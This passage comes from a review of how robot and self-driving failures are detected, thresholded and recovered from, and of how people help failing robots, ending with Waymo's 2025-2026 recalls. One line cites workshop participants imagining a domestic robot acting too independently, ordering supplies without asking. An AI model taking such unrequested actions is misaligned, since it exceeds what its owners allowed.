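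The results on the real robot were much weaker. In one task, the robot had to put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. The main version of MIND ranked a failed run above a good one 70% of the time, but the 95% interval ran from 44% to 95%, so it may have been no better than guessing. The best of several variants detected 8 of 11 failures, with one false alarm in 8 good runs. Its alarms typically came two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. Choosing the best variant after seeing the results probably makes it look better than it is. Ahmed and colleagues blame the weak results on the recordings, because the operator stopped each failing run after about two seconds, which left MIND few examples of failure to learn from. Its explanations were less reliable than its alarms, and were right about the kind of failure in 3 of the 8 stove failures that could be checked.

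An alarm is most useful before a failure happens, but predicting failures on real robots is still hard. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor using only the part of each failed run before the failure, and credited it only for alarms raised by then. The share of failures it caught depends on how many false alarms the tester accepts. Averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%, it caught 48% of a real robot's failures in time on familiar tasks and 26% on unfamiliar ones.

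### Setting the alarm threshold

Each of these methods except the vision-language model produces a score, and the tester has to decide how high it must be to raise an alarm. Conformal prediction sets this threshold using recorded good runs. Suppose the tester has 99 of them and sorts the highest score from each run from lowest to highest. To allow false alarms in 5% of good runs, the tester uses the 95th score as the threshold. A new good run of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 runs, and it raises a false alarm only if its highest score is one of the five highest, which has a 5% probability.

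With *n* good runs and an allowed false-alarm rate *α*, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, counting from the lowest. This works for any distribution of scores, but a 5% limit requires at least 19 runs. Agia calibrated the real chair-pushing monitor on 10 good runs, so even a threshold set at the highest score guarantees only a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 11, or about 9%.

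Some scores rise naturally during a run, so a threshold can also change over time. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses 30% of the calibration runs to find the average score at each step, and the other 70% to decide how far above that average the threshold should be.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it, so testers have to use failed runs to measure separately what share of failures the monitor catches. The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of calibration runs that testers might have collected. In the example with 99 runs, about one set in twenty gives a threshold with an actual false-alarm rate above 9%.

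The most serious limitation is that new runs must resemble the calibration runs. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) states that its guarantee applies only to successful runs under familiar conditions, yet a robot most needs a monitor when conditions are unfamiliar. In *SAFE*'s tests on new tasks, the monitor raised more false alarms than the limit allowed in three of five settings. Podolinsky and colleagues ran 14 experiments with different sets of tasks. Thresholds from a standard conformal method kept within the false-alarm limit in 57% to 71% of the experiments on familiar tasks, and in at most 21% on unfamiliar ones. The shortfall on familiar tasks is expected, because a threshold that is right on average will be too low in some experiments.

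Podolinsky and colleagues propose a stricter procedure that also uses failed runs. It accepts a threshold only if the data show, with 90% confidence, that the monitor keeps false alarms below a set limit and catches enough failures in time. Every threshold it accepted met both targets on familiar tasks, but on unfamiliar tasks 40% to 86% of them stayed within the false-alarm limit. In 4 to 7 of the 14 experiments, depending on the limit, it accepted no threshold. This is useful because the team learns before deployment that the monitor isn't good enough. However, the false-alarm limits they tried were loose, allowing false alarms in 10% to 50% of successful runs.

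### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of a robot's runs fail, and a monitor catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of good runs. In 10,000 runs, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Good runs | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real. The monitor is fairly accurate, but there are 99 good runs for every failed one, so even a small share of the good runs produces most of the alarms. In general, if *π* is the share of runs that fail, *c* the share of failures caught and *f* the false-alarm rate,

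share of alarms that are real = *πc* / (*πc* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

In a laboratory test like the one with the chair, where half the runs failed, 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. If one run in 1,000 failed, only 2% would be. Podolinsky and colleagues use this formula to guarantee that at least 58% to 71% of their monitor's alarms are real. They can do this only because their robots failed often. With false alarms allowed in at least 10% of successful runs, even a guarantee of 58% requires at least 12% of runs to fail.

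If 1% of runs fail, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9% for half the alarms to be real. Guaranteeing that rate with conformal prediction requires at least 109 successful calibration runs.

A team can also add a second check. If it confirms 90% of the real alarms and wrongly confirms 10% of the false ones, 81 real alarms and about 50 false ones remain, so 62% are real. But the two checks together miss 19 failures instead of 10. The calculation assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes, but the same glare could easily cause errors in both. Sentinel instead accepts an alarm from either part, so it catches more failures but raises more false alarms.

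Whether 15% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If every alarm makes the robot pause for five seconds, the 495 false alarms add about 41 minutes of pauses over 10,000 runs. If each one takes a person two minutes to handle, they add 16.5 hours of work.

### Retrying, restoring and stopping

The right response to a real alarm depends on what the failure has done to the scene. A non-degrading failure leaves the scene essentially as it was, as when a gripper closes just short of a mug. The robot can open the gripper and try again. A degrading failure changes the scene so that the same attempt can no longer work, as when the gripper knocks the mug over. The robot has to stand the mug up before it retries. (This has nothing to do with the "degradative" effects in Thierauf and Scheutz's scheme.)

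Retrying works well when a failure was partly due to chance, as it often was on the hammering task that Sheng and colleagues used. It works badly when the cause remains, so a robot should limit its retries and then try a different approach.

*RoboClaw* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a vision-language model checks whether each step of a long task has succeeded. If a step fails, the model can rerun the same policy or switch to another. After repeated failures, it makes a new plan using other skills, and it calls a person if that fails too.

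To collect training data without a person resetting the scene each time, Li and colleagues also trained policies that undo an action, such as taking a bottle back out of a drawer. These policies worked in 36 to 43 of 50 attempts, depending on the object. The robot used them after it had completed the original task successfully. Restoring a scene after a failure could be harder, because a dropped bottle may have rolled away.

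Restoring the scene before a retry helps even if it doesn't always work. Suppose a robot succeeds in 80% of attempts, and retries are independent. If no failures are degrading, allowing one retry raises the success rate to 96%. If every failure is degrading and the robot can restore the scene 75% of the time, one retry raises the success rate from 80% to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 92%.

A robot can sometimes correct itself before a failure happens. When their monitor raised an alarm, Podolinsky and colleagues paused the robot, moved its gripper towards the mushroom it was about to miss, and let the policy continue. The robot then grasped the mushroom. They demonstrated this but didn't measure how often such corrections work. Their monitor also predicts the kind of failure, and they suggest responding to the riskiest of its three most likely predictions by stopping, retrying or handing over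 to a person.

If the robot can't recover, it should stop safely. An arm that is moving at 0.5 m/s and can decelerate at 2 m/s² needs a quarter of a second and about 6 cm to stop. The monitor adds delay. In the simulations by Podolinsky and colleagues, the policy issued 0.4 seconds of actions at a time and the monitor checked once per batch. If something slipped just after a check, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 20 cm before the next check. The robot therefore also needs a simple, fast check, such as a limit on contact force, that can stop the arm without waiting for the monitor.

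The safe state depends on the machine and what it is doing. An arm can usually hold still, but a gripper that opens when it loses power will drop a pan of hot oil. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit from behind, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. Engineers should choose a safe state for each activity and test the move into it like any other scenario. Those tests should include stops during runs where nothing is wrong, since most alarms may be false.

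### One detector and one recovery program per failure mode

*RoboCoEvo*, published in November 2026, uses detection and recovery to improve the policy itself. An AI agent running on GPT-6 Astra reviews a sample of failed runs and groups them into failure modes, each defined by the step where the robot got stuck and the pattern of events around it. For each mode, the agent writes two programs:

- **The detector** searches the recordings of all failed runs for that pattern. It marks the moment when the failure appears and an earlier moment when the robot could still have avoided it.
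- **The recovery program** starts from such a moment in the simulator and completes the step that had failed. The agent revises it until it succeeds in at least 70% of cases it was not developed on.

After the policy has trained on the successful recoveries, its new failures start the next round. The table gives results from three sets of simulated household and tabletop tasks, in per cent:

| Tasks | Success rate at first | After one round | After two rounds | Old detectors on the new policy's failures | Revised detectors |
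|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin | 79 | 90 | 93 | 60 | 93 |
| RoboCasa | 79 | 88 | 91 | 72 | 94 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K | 23 | 29 | 34 | 54 | 96 |

The policy learned to recover from failures as well as avoid them. On RoboTwin, it recovered by itself from 18% of the targeted failures before training and 54% after one round.

Using one recovery program for each failure mode mattered a great deal. On a trash-pickup task, the researchers tried having a separate agent write a new program for every failure. This lowered the success rate from 43% to 20%, whereas the full method raised it to 58%. They think the separate programs solved similar problems in too many different ways for the policy to learn from. Each figure comes from only 40 runs, but the gap between the two methods is too large to be chance.

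A higher success rate can also hide where the robot now fails. In a meat-canning task, the policy never completed the whole task, before or after training. At first, it failed to get the jar out of the cupboard in 51% of runs. After two rounds of training, this dropped to 3%, and most runs got as far as fetching the sausage, which became the new obstacle.

*RoboCoEvo*'s detectors search recordings after the event, and the improved policy runs without them, so they are not yet runtime monitors. They also read exact object positions from the simulator. A live version on a real robot would have to estimate those positions from camera images and recognise each pattern while it was still developing.

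Any monitor can lose accuracy when the policy changes. The old detectors identified at least 94% of the original policy's failures, but after a single round of training they identified only 54% to 72% of the new policy's. A conformal threshold has the same weakness because it was calibrated on good runs from the old policy. A team that repairs a policy therefore needs to retest its monitor on new failures and recalibrate the threshold on new good runs.

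## Designing for failures that involve people

Robots that work with people are harder to test because people respond to what the robot does. Suppose a tester replays a recording of a worker handing a tool to a robot arm. If new software makes the arm reach out half a second later, the recorded worker still lets go at the old moment, and the tool falls. A real worker would probably have waited, so this is a false failure. Replaying a recording could also hide a real failure.

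The tester needs a simulated person whose actions depend on the robot's. The rule of three also requires independent rollouts, but people remember what the robot did before. Someone who saw the arm drop a glass on Monday may stand further back on Tuesday, so repeated rollouts with the same person aren't independent.

### Searching with simulated people

In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis tested shared autonomy, in which a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot estimates the person's goal and helps the arm reach it. The simulated person was steering towards one of two or three bottles on a table. The search varied the bottles' positions and bent the person's path by shifting five points along it up to 5 cm sideways. A run failed if the arm had not reached the right bottle within 10 seconds.

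Their quality diversity search sorted scenarios into a grid by the distance between the bottles and by how far the person strayed from a straight path. With two bottles, 10,000 scenarios filled 63% of the cells, compared with 48% for random sampling.

Some failures were predictable, such as the arm going to the wrong bottle because the person steered badly. But the arm also failed when the person steered almost perfectly, if one bottle stood close behind the other. It stopped at the front bottle and stayed there. The software's cost function dropped sharply near any bottle, so as the arm passed the front one, the software assigned a high probability to that bottle being the goal. Its own command then cancelled the person's. Removing the drop fixed the problem in the examples checked.

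This failure also depended on the simulated person, who pushed the joystick more gently as the arm neared the next point on the path. Fontaine and Nikolaidis confirmed that pushing as hard as possible freed the arm, and their pilot studies had shown that real users push harder to correct the robot. A real user would therefore get the right bottle eventually, but would have to push hard against the robot's motion. The simulation exaggerated the effect of a real fault in the cost function.

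Longer tasks make this kind of search slow. In *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2023), Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues studied a task lasting a couple of minutes, in which a person labels three packages while a robot arm stamps them. They trained a neural network to predict where the person and the robot would move and how the task would turn out. The search used these predictions to pick promising scenarios, ran them in the full simulator, and retrained the network on the results. This saved time on the package task, but on the bottle task, where a run takes only seconds, the network took more time than it saved.

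In one failure, the robot estimated that the person was probably not heading for package 2, so it went there itself. The person was heading there too, so the robot had to go back to package 1. In another, the robot guessed the person's goal correctly but moved so close to the limits of its joints that it had to stop and plan again. The search also exposed errors in the simulator, including packages that the real arm could reach but the simulated one couldn't.

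Both studies reproduced failures on a real arm, but neither shows that the failures recur when people act freely. In the package study, a person copied the simulated person's movements in four scenarios. This shows that the robot fails if someone moves that way, but not how often people do. Bhatt and colleagues explain that a study with free participants would need very many people and would have to protect them from unexpected robot movements. By the rule of three, finding a failure that occurs once in 1,000 sessions could take about 3,000 sessions.

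Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest a faster test, in which the tester arranges the objects as they were in the simulated failures and sees whether participants act in ways that cause the same failures. The tester then has to wait only for the rare behaviour, because the rare arrangement of objects is already in place.

Another approach makes the search favour realistic behaviour. *Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He and Erickson, 2023) trained simulated people to make an assistive robot perform badly while still moving like humans, as judged by a neural network. Varying the balance between these two aims shows how badly the robot can perform at each level of naturalness. A robot that fails only when people move very strangely is safer than one that fails during ordinary movements. The study compared its results with failures that arose naturally with real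 users, and found evidence that the method can predict performance in use.

### Simulated users that talk

Testers now often use language models to play people who talk to a robot. *HODAgent* (2026) tests a humanoid service robot with four simulated characters: one who needs step-by-step guidance, one in a hurry, one who simply cooperates, and one who wants evidence for what the robot says. These characters make tests repeatable and respond to what the robot does.

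Simulated users may not respond as people would. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) compared real and simulated users of an AI assistant. Their remarks were similar in length, about six words for people and seven for simulated users, but the simulated users spoke and responded much more often and frequently announced what they would do next. A robot tested with such partners might depend on information that real people don't give.

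Testing with simulated users instead of real people can also change who seems to be at fault. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) tested software agents, not robots. The agent was responsible for 48.9% of the failed tasks with simulated users, but when real people took part, the users were the main source of failure, at 62.2%. Engineers who relied on the simulated users would spend their time correcting the agent's actions and miss the misunderstandings that caused most of the failures with real people.

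### How a person deals with a failure

In *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018) reviewed 52 studies and divided failures into technical failures, which come from the robot's hardware or software, and interaction failures, which come from uncertainty in dealing with people, other agents or the surroundings. Interaction failures include breaches of social norms, such as looking away from someone while talking to them, and several kinds of human error. Carlson's scheme had already covered slips and mistakes, and Honig and Oron-Gilad added lapses, such as forgetting to turn the robot off, and deliberate violations, such as driving it into a wall.

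They also count unexpected behaviour as a failure if a person perceives it as one. A robot that takes a long detour for a good reason may look broken, and someone may press its emergency stop. *Helping or watching it happen*, a study of robot failures in a turn-taking game, notes that people usually have to infer a failure's cause from the robot's visible behaviour, so engineers' categories are of little use to them.

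Honig and Oron-Gilad then describe the stages a person goes through when a robot fails. A problem at any stage can block the later ones. Suppose a chair blocks a hospital delivery robot and a nurse is nearby:

| Stage | What the nurse has to do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Notice the robot's signal | The nurse is reading a chart |
| Comprehension | Work out that the chair is the problem | The robot looks as if it has parked |
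| Belief | Accept that the robot needs help and is safe to approach | It bumped into someone yesterday |
| Motivation | Care enough to act | The delivery is for another ward |
| Decision | Choose what to do | The nurse drags the robot instead of moving the chair |
| Action | Do it correctly | The chair ends up in the robot's new path |

Designers can use the stages to find out why a request for help didn't work. If the nurse didn't notice it, a louder alarm will help, but not if the nurse thinks the robot is dangerous. The model is a proposal based on research into how people respond to warnings, and Honig and Oron-Gilad say it still needs thorough testing. None of the studies they reviewed examined human error, and only a few examined failures that the researchers had not staged.

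### Failures of the company behind the robot

Cameron, Castle-Green and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Domestic Robot Failure Outcomes*, asked people what could go wrong with a robot that loads and unloads a dishwasher. Nine robotics experts and 16 members of the public took part in four workshops and came up with 44 failures. They rated each from 1 to 5 for probability and for impact, and the researchers multiplied the two:

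| Failure | Average risk score (maximum 25) | Workshops that raised it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot causes emotional harm | 25.0 | 1 |
| The company doesn't offer enough reassurance | 23.3 | 3 |
| The company doesn't take responsibility for mistakes | 22.5 | 2 |
| The robot breaches social trust | 20.0 | 1 |
| The robot physically harms users | 8.8 | 4 |
| The robot breaks dishes | 7.3 | 4 |

The top failures are social or corporate, and engineers would find few of them by searching in a simulator. Cameron and colleagues added four items to an existing list of failure sources: the company's business model, value for money, training, and robots that act too independently, for example by ordering dishwasher tablets without asking.

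The ranking is a poor guide to severity, though. Physical harm scored low because participants thought it very unlikely, although some imagined the robot killing someone. Multiplied scores in FMEA have the same weakness. The robot was also imaginary, whereas *Using Online Customer Reviews* covered small household robots that people had bought. That study found that technical failures did more damage than interaction or service failures. But people who were put off by the price or distrusted the company would never have bought a robot to review.

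Participants blamed the user for only one of the 44 failures, which was leaving something like a phone where the robot might wash it. Designers therefore can't expect owners to anticipate their own mistakes. Participants also gave failures higher impact scores when they were unsure of the causes and consequences. The project's own summary, Horizon's *FAILSAFE*, concludes that robots need to communicate clearly.

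### Whether people help a failing robot

For *Interaction Needs and Opportunities for Failing Robots* (2019), Morales, Carter and colleagues had 64 people each watch a large two-armed robot pack groceries. It packed eight items correctly and failed on three. In one failure, it twice fumbled a small cereal box, and the researchers recorded whether the person helped. The other two failures were more alarming. In one, the robot either crushed a bag of crisps or pushed the whole grocery bag off the table. In the other, it either threw a foam potato past the person's shoulder or waved a box close to them.

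When the cereal box came first, 26 of 32 people helped (81%). When it came after the two alarming failures, 19 of 32 did (59%). The difference is 22 percentage points, give or take about 22. It was barely significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.0497), and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10. The people who saw the cereal box last had also watched the robot for longer, so boredom may explain part of the drop. Many participants also suspected that the failures were staged, and only 17 of 64 fully believed they were accidents.

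The 59% is also worrying because these people reached into the workspace of a robot that had just thrown something at them or swung its arm close to them. Robinette and colleagues, in work that Honig and Oron-Gilad review, similarly found that most people in a staged emergency followed a guide robot that had already made mistakes. Designers should therefore not simply try to maximise how much people help, because people should stay away from a robot that has lost control of its arm.

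Evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Lindsey, a tour-guide robot in a museum in Lincoln, England. Del Duchetto, Kucukyilmaz and Hanheide, in *In-the-Wild Failures in a Long-Term HRI Deployment*, recorded 11,325 failures between January 2019 and October 2022. In half of them, visitors ended an activity early or walked away, and the robot had no way to win them back. None of the four characters in *HODAgent* is designed to lose interest like this. For the other failures, Lindsey asked visitors for help:

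| Problem | What Lindsey asked for | Requests | Visitors helped | Problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its bumper had hit something | A slight push | 3,525 | 91% | 91% |
| It was stuck near an obstacle | Someone to drag it clear | 1,631 | 67% | 43% |
| Its emergency button was pressed | Someone to release the button | 340 | 49% | 49% |
| It had lost track of its position | Someone to fetch staff | 121 | 32% | 6% |
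| It was in a closed area | Someone to fetch staff | 44 | 34% | 0% |

Del Duchetto and colleagues suggest that visitors help more when a request is easy to understand and carry out. The results for the bumper and for fetching staff fit this explanation, but those for the emergency button don't. Releasing the button is easy, yet only about half of those requests succeeded. Visitors may have been reluctant to touch an emergency control, or may have pressed it on purpose. The 91% could also be too high, because Lindsey counts any detected push as help.

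### Choosing the signal

Honig and Oron-Gilad review an experiment by Cha and colleagues in which sound alerted people that a robot needed help and light indicated how urgently. Brooks found that untrained bystanders could tell from simple icons whether a robot was working properly and safe to be near. When Morales and colleagues asked their 64 participants how a robot should signal a problem, 29 suggested spoken or other audio messages, and 14 suggested facial expressions.

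A face is a less reliable signal. In the grocery study, 24 of 32 people helped when the robot's screen showed expressions, compared with 21 of 32 when it was blank, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some people thought the robot was angry with them, and one concluded that a failure was deliberate because the robot had looked angry.

Morales and colleagues didn't test a signal telling people to keep away, although they say robots need one. Until someone shows that people obey such a signal, the robot should also cut power to a faulty arm whenever that is safe. Designers can also reduce the danger before anything breaks down. In *Failing Gracefully*, Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026) propose planning movements according to how likely a breakdown is to affect nearby people, pets or objects, and how badly. A robot might then take a longer route to keep a hot pan away from a child.

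### Deciding when to ask

A robot can try to recover by itself before asking a person for help. In STRANDS, an earlier long-running project that Del Duchetto and colleagues describe, robots could wait and try again, or reverse their last few movements. They asked a bystander for a push only if these methods failed. About a third of all failures eventually needed human help.

Lindsey's results suggest that the decision should also depend on the problem. When the robot was lost, asking visitors to fetch staff worked in only 7 of 121 cases, so alerting the staff directly would make more sense. The robot could also drive around an open area until it recognised its position.

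Asking for help too often bothers people. In the earlier example of a monitor whose alarms were 15% real, a robot that asked for help at every alarm would do so needlessly 85% of the time. In a laboratory study by Bajones and colleagues, all 38 participants were willing to help with repeated failures, but the study doesn't show how they would feel after a month. *PACT* (2026) uses ten simulated people to study when a household robot should ask questions over several days. It checked, among other things, whether the simulated people's daily intentions resembled those of real people, but a simulated person could pass that check and still be far more patient than a real one.

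### Wording the question

Researchers have tested the wording of a robot's requests for help more than most other design choices. Knepper and colleagues built a system that asked for exactly the help the robot needed, and people helped faster and more accurately than they did with general requests. "Please move the chair behind me" should therefore work better than "I need help". Gieselmann also found that people preferred specific questions and found vague ones confusing, but that study had at most ten participants.

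Srinivasan and Takayama found that people were more willing to help a robot when its request was small and friendly. They were also nearly 50% quicker to help when they believed the robot was autonomous rather than remotely controlled by a person. Blaming the user is a bad idea, because Groom and colleagues found that it made people less comfortable with the robot, even when they probably knew the mistake was theirs.

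The evidence on apologies conflicts. In an online survey by Lee and colleagues, an apology made a robot seem more competent and likeable. When Engelhardt and Hansson compared apologising, ignoring the failure and asking the person to help solve it, apologising scored lowest for likeability and perceived intelligence. Both results concern people's opinions of the robot, so they don't show which wording gets a stuck robot moving again.

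### Handling a wrong answer

A person helping a robot can misunderstand its question, guess, or do the wrong thing, as when a remote assistant gave a Waymo car in Austin a wrong answer. Handling these mistakes is the least tested part of the design. In 2018, Honig and Oron-Gilad found no strategies for recovering from human errors, such as an equivalent of a computer's "undo" command. Giuliani, Tian and colleagues write in *Errors and mistakes in human-robot interactions* (2026) that robots still often fail to detect such errors.

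Lindsey shows why checking matters. In 379 of the 1,085 cases (35%) where visitors moved it after it got stuck, it still failed to reach its destination. It could detect these failures because it then attempted the journey. But after a collision, a push is enough to let it move again, even though the push doesn't show that the way is clear.

A safer robot would treat an answer as evidence instead of an order. Suppose a delivery robot's sensors indicate a 90% chance that a glass door is closed. It asks a passer-by, who says the door is open. If passers-by are right 95% of the time, the chance that the door is closed is still

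0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 32%.

The robot should therefore approach slowly and be ready to stop. If a second person also says the door is open, the chance that it is closed falls to about 2%, unless both people could have mistaken the same clean pane of glass for an open doorway.

Testers can include wrong answers in the search by treating the helper's reply as another disturbance, with a probability based on how often real helpers make mistakes. They can then search for situations in which one wrong answer is enough to cause harm. Engineers can require a second check in those situations or make the robot wait for trained staff.

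## Whether fixes hold in service: the Waymo recalls of 2025 and 2026

Waymo's recent recalls let outsiders follow how several fixes performed on the road. A US manufacturer that finds a safety defect must file a report with NHTSA describing the defect and the remedy. Because Waymo owns its cars and updates them remotely, its remedies are usually new software or new limits on where the cars may drive. The filings contain Waymo's own account of each failure, and later incidents help show whether the remedy worked.

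### School buses

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, and stay stopped while it shows its signals, which are flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early.

Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The driving software has features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After this, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. The features were older, but according to Waymo the behaviour appeared only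 with this release.

The first event that Waymo later traced to the defect happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued while the stop arm was still out. Waymo's own monitoring detected it. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped beside a school bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. The regulator, NHTSA, learned of the Atlanta incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) noted that the fleet drove about two million miles a week and judged that earlier incidents were likely.

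On 30 October, Waymo decided to issue an urgent update, which it installed on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, the vehicles no longer prioritise getting out of the way over waiting for the school bus. Waymo linked the defect to 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, but to no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service.

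BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the violations continued after the update, with Austin school officials counting at least five. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) puts the Austin total for the school year at 20 by early January, though later press reports give 19.

Another incident, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes it from video. A school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m., with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan,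 answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles passed while the bus was stopped, four of them before the Waymo.

The November update could not have prevented this just by changing the car's priorities, because the car had already stopped and sent a sensible query to a remote assistant. It moved because it acted on a wrong answer. The car could have kept waiting until its own sensors showed that the stop arms had retracted. An unnecessary wait would have slightly delayed an empty car, while moving too soon could have injured a child. NHTSA had asked about this weakness nearly six weeks earlier. The first question in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) covers the role of remote assistants in deciding whether a car may pass a stopped school bus.

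On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 vehicles to investigate whether the recall's remedy was adequate. The Straits Times reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the remedy. The query, which is not a finding that the remedy failed, will also look for the causes of those later incidents. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

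### Freeway construction zones

In November 2025, Waymo opened freeway service in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area around San Francisco, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The following spring, cars began driving into construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, lists 13 incidents:

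- **Phoenix, 11 April (one car) and 19 April (five cars).** The cars drove past signs closing a ramp and entered construction zones that had been planned in advance.
- **San Francisco Bay Area, 18 May (seven cars).** The cars drove between cones and entered freeway lanes with active construction.

Waymo restricted freeway driving after the Phoenix incidents until it had measures in place to make its cars more aware of closures, and restricted it again after the Bay Area incidents. Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, told CBS News that there were construction signs and lights and that the car sped up.

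In its filing, Waymo says the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone, so a reader can't tell how many of the incidents each cause explains.

The update, which Waymo began installing on 16 June, addressed both causes. It made the car better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones more weight against other hazards, and made the car slow down when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved how it identified planned closures and made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered one. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

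Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again by October. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes from the company's next recall filing, which lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo made a further change on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Three days later, three more cars entered lanes coned off for construction.

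On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (The Straits Times) attributes the ban to two incidents. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day a car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were conducting a traffic break. In a traffic break, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across every lane to hold back the traffic behind them (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*).

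The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo points out that these incidents caused no injuries or collisions. It has also stopped its freeway service in other states, but continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

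Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the recall documents that both cover 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The recall for closed freeway lanes has no permanent remedy yet, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

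The other recall followed a collision on 8 May at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that the car stopped when an officer told it to. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished installing an update for this on 6 November.

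### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. The failure was in the car's response to the water, so better detection alone would not have prevented it.

The same day, Waymo used weather-based controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving when and where flooding was more likely on faster roads. It then recalled 3,791 vehicles. The filing describes these limits as an interim remedy, and NHTSA asked Waymo to submit an amended report once it could describe the final remedy.

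CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. This suggests the first limits were too narrow, although some of those streets may have been slower roads that the recall did not cover. Waymo's announcement of its World Model included a generated flood, but the recall filing doesn't mention simulation.

### One label, several causes

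"Passing a school bus" and "entering a construction zone" describe what a car did. The filings and investigations show several ways in which each can happen. The repairs in the last column are inferences, except where Waymo has described them:

| Failure | What went wrong | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a school bus | The car moved to avoid blocking a priority vehicle | Change the priorities (Waymo's November 2025 update) |
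| | A remote assistant gave a wrong answer | Wait until the stop arm retracts, whatever the answer |
| Entering a construction zone | The car drove past signs closing a ramp | Give the cars advance information about closures (part of Waymo's 2026 remedy) |
| | The car put other hazards first | Change the priorities (Waymo's June 2026 update) |
| | The car didn't recognise the zone | Improve recognition (Waymo's June 2026 update) |

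A repair can completely remove one cause of a failure while other causes keep adding incidents under the same label. This may have happened with the school bus violations. In its December recall filing, Waymo linked no citation after 14 November to the defect, although Austin officials were reporting later violations. Waymo may have judged that those had other causes, or it may not have finished investigating them. The causes of the later incidents are not public, so nobody outside Waymo and NHTSA can tell which.

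Grouping by what the car did can also separate failures that belong together. In the school-bus defect, the Austin incident and the collision at the police-controlled intersection, the car correctly stopped or slowed, then moved before it was safe. The causes were an error about whether it was blocking the bus, a wrong answer, and a blocked view of the officer. One specification would cover all three: after stopping for a signal, the car must stay stopped until the person or vehicle that gave the signal withdraws it. A tester could then search for anything that makes the car break this rule. Waymo may already test for this, but its filings treat the failures separately.

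The school-bus defect also shows why engineers need to test a change together with everything that uses it. The priority-vehicle features had not caused this behaviour before, and the new prediction method may have been more accurate on average. Combining them caused the failure. If engineers had tested the predictions alone, they could have recorded an improvement and missed the defect.

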